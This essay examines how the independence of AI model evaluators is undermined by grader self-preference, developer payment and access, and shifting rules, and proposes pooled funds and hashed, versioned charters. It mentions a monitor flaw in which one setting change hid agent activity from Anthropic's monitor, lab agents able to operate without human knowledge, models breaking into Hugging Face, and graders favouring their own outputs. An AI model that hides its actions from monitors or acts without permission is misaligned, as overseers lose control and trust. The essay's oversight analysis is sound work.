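Gemma's figure is mostly due to its tendency to pick whichever answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its choice in 78.8 per cent of cases. Evaluators should therefore show the grader each pair in both orders and publish how often the result changes, or they may mistake this tendency for favouritism.

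Adding graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ, the average of *n* graders is about as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine graders are worth only two. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli with almost exactly that title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. They also cite earlier evidence that a diverse panel can outperform a single grader, so panels are still worth using. The gain comes from including different kinds of model, and a developer that adds three more of its own gets little of it.

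### Hidden names, human scores and disclosure

Hiding who wrote each answer didn't reduce the graders' bias in the medical experiment. On the same 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The graders were apparently responding to something in the text itself, such as style or formatting. Hiding names is easy to do and to enforce with software, and it may still prevent other biases, but it isn't a substitute for abstention.

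A detailed rubric didn't help much either. The bias was 1.22 places when the graders used five written criteria and 1.26 when they ranked the answers by overall quality, using a smaller sample of questions.

Calibration against human scores looks more promising. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating a grader's favouritism from a sample that people have also scored, then subtracting it from the grader's other scores. In their illustration, this would bring the 0.65 back down to 0.40. However, they found that bias varied with the kind of task and the quality being judged, so an estimate from summaries may be wrong for open-ended questions. A new version of the grader also needs a new estimate.

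Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. Awuni and colleagues kept the judgments of two annotators, who agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. When a program can run the code or check the calculation, evaluators can avoid much of the problem by using that program instead of an AI grader.

Disclosure takes almost no effort. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the International Network's guidance, tells evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods they used. They should publish the grading model's name and version, and each grader's results separately. Readers can then exclude the results of a grader they distrust, as in the table above.

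### Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work

Developers also use their own models to measure things that are harder to check than a medical answer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, used ratings from the company's own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development was led by its model Claude. The estimate was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

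The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. The level below is collaboration, in which Claude does large parts of the work under close human direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026).

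The line between these two levels is a matter of judgment, and much of the work falls near it, since Claude at least collaborated on about 90 per cent. If the rating model moved one in ten collaborative tasks up a level and made no other mistakes, a true share of 19 per cent would appear as 26:

19 + 0.1 × (90 − 19) ≈ 26.

There is no evidence that this happened. The experiments on self-preference had models compare the quality of answers, which is a different task from deciding who led a project. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would benefit more from a figure that is too high or too low. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the chief executive's call for slower AI development, but it could also bring tighter regulation. The rise since February, from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent, is more reliable than the level because a constant bias can't explain it. This holds only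 if Anthropic used the same rating model and instructions throughout.

Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The company could reduce this risk by having people and another developer's model rate a random sample of the same tasks, and publishing how often the ratings differed. Anthropic presumably wouldn't want to send its research records to a rival, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures, but its redactions to METR's 2026 assessment suggest that the public may not see all the evaluators' evidence.

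### When the best grader has to abstain

All these remedies assume that graders from different developers are reasonably independent, which may become less true. Researchers compared more than 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*. The grader models also gave higher scores to models with errors similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for real differences in performance.

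Training one company's model on text from another's can add to this similarity. An abstention rule should therefore define a family by more than the company name, and could include any model built from the grader's weights or trained largely on its answers. Outsiders often can't see the training data, so they would have to rely on the developer's declaration or compare the models' mistakes.

A strict rule may also exclude the most accurate grader. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with human scores, but both favoured their own outputs. A weaker, impartial grader can still produce a better ranking. Suppose a developer's model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and a rival's answers 75 per cent. An impartial grader that gets one verdict in five wrong would score them 62 and 65, which are too low but in the right order.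 The developer's own grader gets one verdict in 20 wrong, except that it passes a quarter of the wrong answers from the developer's model. It would score them 74 and 72.5, which puts the wrong model first. More questions would reduce the random error in both results but wouldn't remove the favouritism.

This argument is weaker when the aim is to find a rare and subtle fault that only the best model can recognise. The conflicted grader can then list the faults it finds, much as a recused person can answer written questions, and people or a model from another developer can check them and decide the score. The checkers should also read a sample of the answers in which the grader found no faults, since favouritism is most likely to be hidden there.

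## Who pays and appoints outside evaluators

Developers choose most of their outside evaluators and often pay them. An evaluator that has a serious disagreement with a developer may lose both its income and its access to unreleased models. Most evaluators' independence rules deal with income, but access may matter more.

### Three payment policies

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators deserve fair pay and the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It describes this as an arrangement for now, until the field has developed to a point where other mechanisms may be promising.

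A market price has some advantages. Fees help an evaluator compete with AI companies for staff, and it doesn't need a donor to cover its losses. The drawback is that the evaluator will want the next contract. Suppose it makes a profit of $200,000 on each one, and a favourable report gives it a 90 per cent chance of being rehired, while an unfavourable report gives it only a 40 per cent chance. Reporting a bad result then has an expected cost of

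(0.9 − 0.4) × $200,000 = $100,000.

Apollo's ban on pay that depends on the result doesn't remove this cost, because the fee for the current contract is the same whatever the evaluator finds.

Apollo's ban on investments from companies it evaluates has become more important since January 2026, when it announced that it was leaving the organisation that had sponsored it and becoming a public benefit corporation. This type of for-profit company has a stated public purpose and can sell shares to investors.

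METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, plus a small income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. METR now also bans donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to such gifts as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

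METR can afford this policy because it is good at raising money. It received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller evaluator might have to choose between charging developers and closing. Donors may also have interests of their own. Although METR refuses company money, critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

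SecureBio's practice lies between these two. Developers typically pay when it evaluates their models, and OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for an evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio also does unpaid work and promises to tell readers whether the work they are reading was paid for. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has less profit to lose than one that charges a market price, but it still needs the next contract to pay its staff.

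### Dependence without payment

METR receives no fees from the companies whose models it tests, but it uses a large amount of free computing from them and needs their permission to study models that aren't public. A METR report quoted by NPR says that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The report also disclosed that METR worked from a research centre that hosted some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

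METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how this dependence can affect an evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation highly robust.

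The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way:

- Any company could withdraw, without public notice, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
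- Companies could remove or anonymise any of that information. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR objected to removals only when they passed a relatively high bar.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

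Leaving out a claim that the evidence doesn't support is good practice if METR treated flattering claims the same way. Letting companies leave unnoticed seems more harmful, because those with bad results can drop out and the published report will then tend to cover companies with good ones. All four companies named in the report stayed, but readers of a future report under the same terms couldn't tell whether another company had left.

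METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for disclosure in future assessments. Its dependence on access hasn't stopped it from criticising a developer. In 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The review is good evidence that METR can publish unwelcome findings, though there is no way to count how many findings an evaluator has softened.

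Developers can also use their control over access to limit how much an evaluator finds. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before releasing it. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end got four days, according to NPR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If SecureBio had refused such a short period, OpenAI could have released the model without SecureBio's evaluation.

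### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

In 2026 SecureBio accepted a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company and has almost the same board. The money went to SecureBio's detection division, which looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. A separate division of SecureBio evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's.

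The evaluators might go easier on OpenAI in the hope that the foundation will give their colleagues more money. The foundation also has a financial interest in the evaluations, because its endowment consists of its stake in OpenAI and would shrink if a report reduced the company's value.

SecureBio has some protection against this. The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and tasks, and the grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation formal control over what SecureBio says about AI models. The foundation also asked to review SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies to make sure they were strong enough.

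The best evidence in SecureBio's favour is its evaluation of GPT-5.5. At that time the grant looked likely but the foundation had not yet decided, and the leaders of the AI division knew about it. The evaluators still reported a serious fault in the model. On several tests, it appeared to deflect a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one with information just as useful for the original purpose. This suggests that the prospect of $17.2 million didn't stop them from publishing criticism, although one report can't rule out their gradually becoming more lenient over several years.

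Defenders of the grant also correctly note that ordinary evaluation fees create a closer tie, because the money goes directly to the evaluators, but this is a reason to worry about the fees as well. Because of its size, the grant may also be much harder to replace than the fee for one evaluation.

If SecureBio had, like Apollo, banned grants from companies it evaluates, and had treated the foundation and the company as one organisation, it would have had to refuse this grant. Refusing it would have meant a weaker early-warning system for pandemics, unless another donor had stepped in. A charter should at least specify whether a developer's foundation counts as the developer, so that nobody has to decide this while considering a large grant.

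Even if the grant does not bias SecureBio's reports, OpenAI could cite it as proof that it takes biological risks seriously and feel less pressure to improve its own safeguards. SecureBio can keep criticising those safeguards, but rules for evaluators cannot stop a company from taking credit for a gift.

### When companies choose their inspectors

Credit-rating agencies are the standard warning against letting a company choose and pay its own evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

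Shopping around can inflate results even if every agency is honest, just as testing ten variants did in the earlier example. With the same random error as in that example, a developer that published the highest of three unbiased evaluators' scores would gain about 1.7 points on average. The agencies' wish for repeat business adds a second source of bias.

The crisis doesn't show how much better the ratings would have been if someone else had chosen the agencies. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India gives much stronger evidence because it compared the two systems directly. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

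The experiment took place in the industrial state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator required many factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
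- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate according to these re-checks.

The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. The researchers arranged independent measurements at both groups of factories so they could check the accuracy of the auditors' reports under each system.

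Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

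Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings. The worst polluters made the largest reductions.

### How much of the Gujarat result applies to AI

The experiment shows that the reforms worked as a package, but not which of them caused the improvement, because every factory under the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Random assignment and central payment remove an auditor's reason to please the factory, while re-checks make a false report risky, and either mechanism could explain much of the improvement. The bonus for accuracy was added a year later, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors also had more experience with re-checks. An AI fund that assigned and paid evaluators without checking their work would therefore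 differ from the system that succeeded in Gujarat.

Re-checks are harder in AI than for factory chimneys, where two engineers who take measurements a few weeks apart should get similar readings if the factory hasn't changed its equipment. Two competent evaluators can get very different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A second evaluator can still rerun the first evaluator's tests and regrade a sample of the answers, as long as the developer keeps the tested version available. This would catch invented or badly marked results, but not an evaluator who made too little effort.

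The bonus for accuracy raises the same difficulty. It wouldn't break the usual ban on pay that depends on the result, because an auditor could earn it with either a favorable or an unfavorable report. But whoever awards the bonus has to know the right answer. This might work for grading answers, where another grader can check a sample, but it would be very hard for a judgment about whether a model might escape human control.

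The fall in pollution may be the result least likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Factories had a reason to clean up because their auditors reported to a regulator that could punish polluters. AI evaluators mostly report to the public and to developers, who can decide what to do about a bad result. Better incentives for evaluators should make their reports more accurate, but they won't make models safer unless somebody acts on those reports.

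The number of developers and evaluators also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could measure chimney emissions, whereas AI has a few leading developers and, according to an estimate that NPR quotes, a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. If only two or three evaluators qualify for a lottery, it still prevents a developer from choosing its favourite, but the developer can easily stay on good terms with all of them.

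### How a pooled fund would work

The main proposal for AI is a fund that collects money from developers and hires evaluators on their behalf. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a voluntary version run by an independent nonprofit. Companies would contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and rotate those who worked with a single company.

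Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring companies to pay for outside evaluations. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified and check the quality of their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, then choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator.

Under this plan, evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a test proposal. A committee with fixed terms and its own recusal rules would first judge bids on technical quality, security and expertise, then compare prices only among those that passed. If several evaluators qualified, they could take turns or compete. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but couldn't propose one it preferred.

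The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence and the final report, but wouldn't see the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, so their pay would give them no reason to exaggerate.

| Arrangement | Source of the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
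| Ordinary evaluation contract | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| METR | Mostly donors | METR and the developer agree | Mostly donors |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Voluntary contributions, mainly from AI companies | The fund | The fund |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | Compulsory fees from AI companies | The fund administrator | The fund administrator |

In the earlier example of a $200,000 profit, an unfavourable report had an expected cost to the evaluator of $100,000. That cost would fall to nothing if a fund gave each of five equally qualified evaluators a 20 per cent chance of the next job, regardless of their past findings. Evaluators might still worry about the fund administrator's opinion of them. A single buyer of evaluations would also have great influence over the field, and evaluators might learn which risks its committee took seriously. Published selection rules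 and fixed terms would help.

Voluntary funding is the weak point of Koivula and Tlaie's plan. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could provide the first funding and bring the founding members together. This would start the plan quickly, but companies that disliked the results could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about content, has a similar problem. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

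A simpler option needs no fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person", and either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. The firm pays in both cases, but it cannot shop around for a reviewer when the regulator makes the appointment.

None of these designs gives evaluators access by itself. A developer could pay its fee promptly and then allow only four days of testing. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore legally require companies to share what evaluators need, and would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. The second rule is easy to adopt and would help even without a law, because a developer could no longer expect to get a clean report by withholding information.

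### Cost, delay and scarce expertise

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that their levy would raise about $10 million to $50 million a year from each leading company, roughly what large American companies pay for audits. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, an average of at least $200 million a year each. The leading developers can afford a fund, but a small company might need a lower fee, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale.

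Delay is a more serious problem. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If a fund spent three weeks collecting bids and two weeks agreeing a contract, and testing then took the 20 business days described as necessary in AEF-1, the process would take nine weeks and end after the next model had come out.

A fund could avoid most of this delay by appointing evaluators in advance, perhaps for a year at a time. It could finish the contract and security checks before the developer had a model ready, leaving only the four weeks of testing. But an evaluator appointed for a year will get to know the developer's staff, so the fund would need to rotate evaluators at the end of each year.

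A shortage of experts limits all these plans. A fund that chose at random from everyone available might send a cybersecurity specialist to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Choosing by skill avoids this mistake, but if only two organisations can test for a particular danger, both will know they are likely to get the work. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund for training, shared methods and new evaluators. That spending wouldn't help for the first few years, and most of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet.

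These objections are good reasons for a fund to begin with the most important evaluations, such as tests for severe dangers at a few leading companies, and leave ordinary product tests to the existing market. The fund should set aside money from the start to repeat some evaluations, since nobody knows whether the Gujarat system would have worked without re-checks.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

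In September 2026, when these proposals had not yet been put into practice, AI companies started to invite outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to give an outside team continuing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

The most detailed public agreement is between Anthropic and METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, confidential legal advice and details of the models' architecture are normally off limits.

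Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which let a company remove any non-public information about itself. According to The Straits Times, METR was to use its own funding, so its donors would pay for checks on a company that could easily afford them.

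NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access and publication rights that Anthropic offers outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is at the top level, which has similar publication rights and adds access like an employee's.

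SecureBio started at the lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Under its own principles, SecureBio controls the wording of its public reports, but at this level Anthropic decides whether they are published. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means that SecureBio could hope to move up a level while it was judging Anthropic's work.

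Anthropic still chooses which evaluators come in and which level they reach. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

### Accenture's two roles

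Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the project. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the project's tasks as testing and attacking models, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Many details were still undecided when the companies announced the deal in September. A month later, NDTV reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with less access and fewer rights to publish than METR had.

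Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. But Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), and the same report could help that business, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict.

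Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. It defended this by citing the urgency of the work and said long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. But in October it said that evaluators of its most advanced models needed to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. It is hard to see how Accenture meets that condition. The evaluators' open letter on embedded assessors, which came out the same day as the Accenture deal, would apparently exclude Accenture because of its other business with Anthropic.

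There are still arguments for involving Accenture. It knows how businesses use AI, and it can hire and train many more people than a small nonprofit. It has many other clients, so it may be less afraid of losing Anthropic than an evaluator with two or three customers. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

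Anthropic could use this capacity without relying on Accenture's independence. Accenture could run tests and report faults as a contractor, while an evaluator without a business relationship checked its work and wrote the public assessment. Accenture should also keep the evaluators' pay and budget separate from its sales of Claude. Disclosing the potential conflict would have been the easiest fix, but NPR found that neither company's announcement mentioned it.

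### Better access, closer relationships

Evaluators inside a company can find things they would probably miss from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitor covered only activity with the label of Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, which hid it from the monitor. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

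OpenAI has allowed similar work. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could ask more questions and fill gaps in the data. In a later project, an employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

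Evaluators who work in a company's offices may still lack full access. During the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Company staff may also avoid sensitive subjects when an evaluator is present, or move the conversation to a channel the evaluator can't read.

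Longer stays solve some of these problems but increase the risk that familiarity will bias evaluators. Other industries have ways to limit this risk. America's nuclear regulator places at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

Anthropic's agreement with METR makes it hard for colleagues outside the company to review the findings, because the six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves the six people who know Anthropic's staff best without an independent colleague to question their judgment. METR and Anthropic could give one or two reviewers access to the evidence under the same confidentiality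 rules, without placing them in the office.

Evaluators also have more to lose when they have access inside the company. METR could replace some of its free computing with donations, but donors can't give it access inside Anthropic. So if pooled money eventually replaces Anthropic's direct payments, the body that controls the fund should also appoint the evaluators for a fixed term. Anthropic could ask that body to remove an evaluator who leaked secrets, but it couldn't end the appointment itself after an unfavourable report.

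## Versioned and hashed rules

A charter, a pass mark or a list of permitted redactions restrains an evaluator only if it stays the same after the results are known. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 22 per cent, and the company then decides that 25 per cent is a more sensible limit. The new limit may be better, but the test means little if the company can change the limit after seeing the score. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting thresholds after seeing outcomes introduces selection bias.

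An evaluator can do the same with its conflict-of-interest charter, probably with less risk of discovery. Few people read a charter until somebody complains, and by then the website may show only the latest version.

### What to settle before the first test

Before testing starts, an evaluator should fix the charter, the evaluation plan, the thresholds and the list of people who have recused themselves. The list is easy to forget, but if it isn't fixed, an evaluator could wait for the scores and then remove a harsh grader by claiming a conflict of interest.

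*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has a useful list of what to include in the plan: the task, the model, the tools, the budgets, the baseline for comparison, the rules on which outputs count as valid, when to stop and how to analyse the results. Under the protocol, every audit that begins uses up part of a preset allowance for statistical error, even if nobody finishes it. An auditor who abandons an unpromising run and starts again therefore uses up more of the allowance.

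An ambiguous rule can still be reinterpreted after its text is locked. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims about compressed models, the researchers registered a margin of 2 percentage points in advance. Their plan also mentioned each claim's own margin, where it stated one. They treated the plan as open to two readings and used the claims' own margins, which raised the number of claims below the audit's threshold from one of 12 to five. A further ruling reduced the number to four, and that figure was public for ten days. On 31 July 2026 they withdrew it and returned to the 2-point margin, which put one of 11 claims below the threshold.

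One loosely worded clause was enough to multiply the headline number, even though nobody had changed the plan. Readers know this because the researchers add dated amendments to their frozen files instead of editing them, and record each time whether they had already looked at the results.

Rules sometimes need to change partway through. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) froze the plan for its third test at 01:28 on 8 October 2026 and amended it at 23:02 the same day, after finding a flaw in how it had measured earlier results. According to the amendment, the team had seen only build statistics and job progress, not answers or scores. The amendment added a corrected measure and kept all the original ones, so readers can compare them. Evaluators who find a mistake in a threshold could likewise report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

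### The version record

A version record should hold a number, a date, the author, the approver, the reason for the change and the exact differences from the previous version. It should also keep the full text of every version.

The law already requires some of this for AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they test for and manage severe risks. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give each update a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. In that time, a company could finish an evaluation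 under its new rules before anyone outside had read them.

The exact differences matter because a summary of changes can leave something out. When OpenAI released a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a sharper focus and stronger requirements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular use. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025), but was happy overall to see an update. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, told readers not to rely on the document's appendix as a changelog because it was incomplete. A program that compares the two texts word by word would have listed every change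 in seconds, including any the company chose not to mention.

### Five steps from a charter to a public fingerprint

When an evaluator keeps the version record on its own website, readers still have to trust the evaluator to report dates honestly. A five-step cryptographic process can remove much of the need for that trust.

1. **Hash the charter.** A standard program called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Any change to the file produces a completely different string. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.
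2. **Link it to the previous version.** The record for version 4 includes the hash of the record for version 3, which includes the hash of the record for version 2. If somebody alters version 2, its hash no longer matches the one in version 3.
3. **Sign it.** The approver signs the record with a secret digital key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. **Get an outside timestamp and publish.** The evaluator sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that moment. The authority never sees the charter. The evaluator then publishes the charter, the record and the timestamp.
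5. **Put the hash in every evaluation report.** This ties the report to one exact text.

Checking the result takes a few minutes. The reader downloads the charter, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the report. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Verification Note* (2026), which accompanies a study of chatbots in 15 countries, gives the command for computing the hash, which is "shasum -a 256" on a Mac or Linux computer and "CertUtil -hashfile" on Windows. The reader then checks the signature and compares the timestamp with the first day of testing. If the timestamp is later, the evaluator can't show that this version existed when testing began.

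Resaving a document in a word processor can change its hash even if the text is the same, so it is best to publish the charter as plain text.

The signature is the part most likely to become unreliable over time. Published collision attacks on SHA-256, which look for two files with the same hash, work only on reduced versions with up to 37 of its 64 steps. But in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common signature method, from 15 March 2027. An evaluator that starts signing charters now should choose a post-quantum method. The same applies to timestamps, which are also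 signatures. Even if a signature fails, old reports offer some protection, because the hash of a forged, backdated charter would not match the one in reports from that period.

### Keeping the history out of its owner's hands

Linking versions doesn't stop the owner of the whole chain from rewriting it. The owner can alter version 2, recompute its hash, put the new hash into version 3, and continue to the end, so that every link matches again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log can provide evidence of tampering, but readers still have to trust its operator if the log stays within the same organisation.

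*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how much researchers can do on their own to make changes to their plans detectable. The team locked its evaluation plans in Git, a version-tracking system, and wrote each plan's hash into the plan's own header. A program recomputes the hash at every change. The paper also lists the hashes, so readers could tell if the team swapped a plan after publication. But Git users can put any date on an entry, and the paper came out after the tests, so only an outside timestamp from before the tests could prove that the plans came first.

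A transparency log goes further by putting the history in a public record where people can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A log for charters could work the same way.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. If it has 1,024 entries, it hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, called the root, remains. This takes ten rounds in total, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The log's operator signs and publishes the root.

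A reader can confirm that a charter is in the log without seeing the other 1,023 entries. The reader starts with the charter's hash, combines it with the partner hash supplied by the log, then combines the result with the next partner, and so on. After ten rounds, the result should match the published root. The proof consists of ten hashes, or 320 bytes, and a proof for a log with about a million entries would have only 20. If somebody had altered the charter's entry, the reader would get a different root.

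A similar proof compares an old root with a new one and shows that entries have only been added to the log since the old root. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for research grant decisions, so that anyone can detect a deleted or altered record.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing a journalist a tree that contains the awkward version of a charter and everybody else a tree without it. Both trees would pass every test above, and nobody would notice the deception unless the journalist compared roots with another reader. The usual defence is to have several independent organisations, called witnesses, sign each new root after checking that it extends the last one they saw. Readers then accept only roots with enough signatures. Evaluators can also make roots easier to compare by printing the current one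 in their reports.

### Commitments to confidential rules

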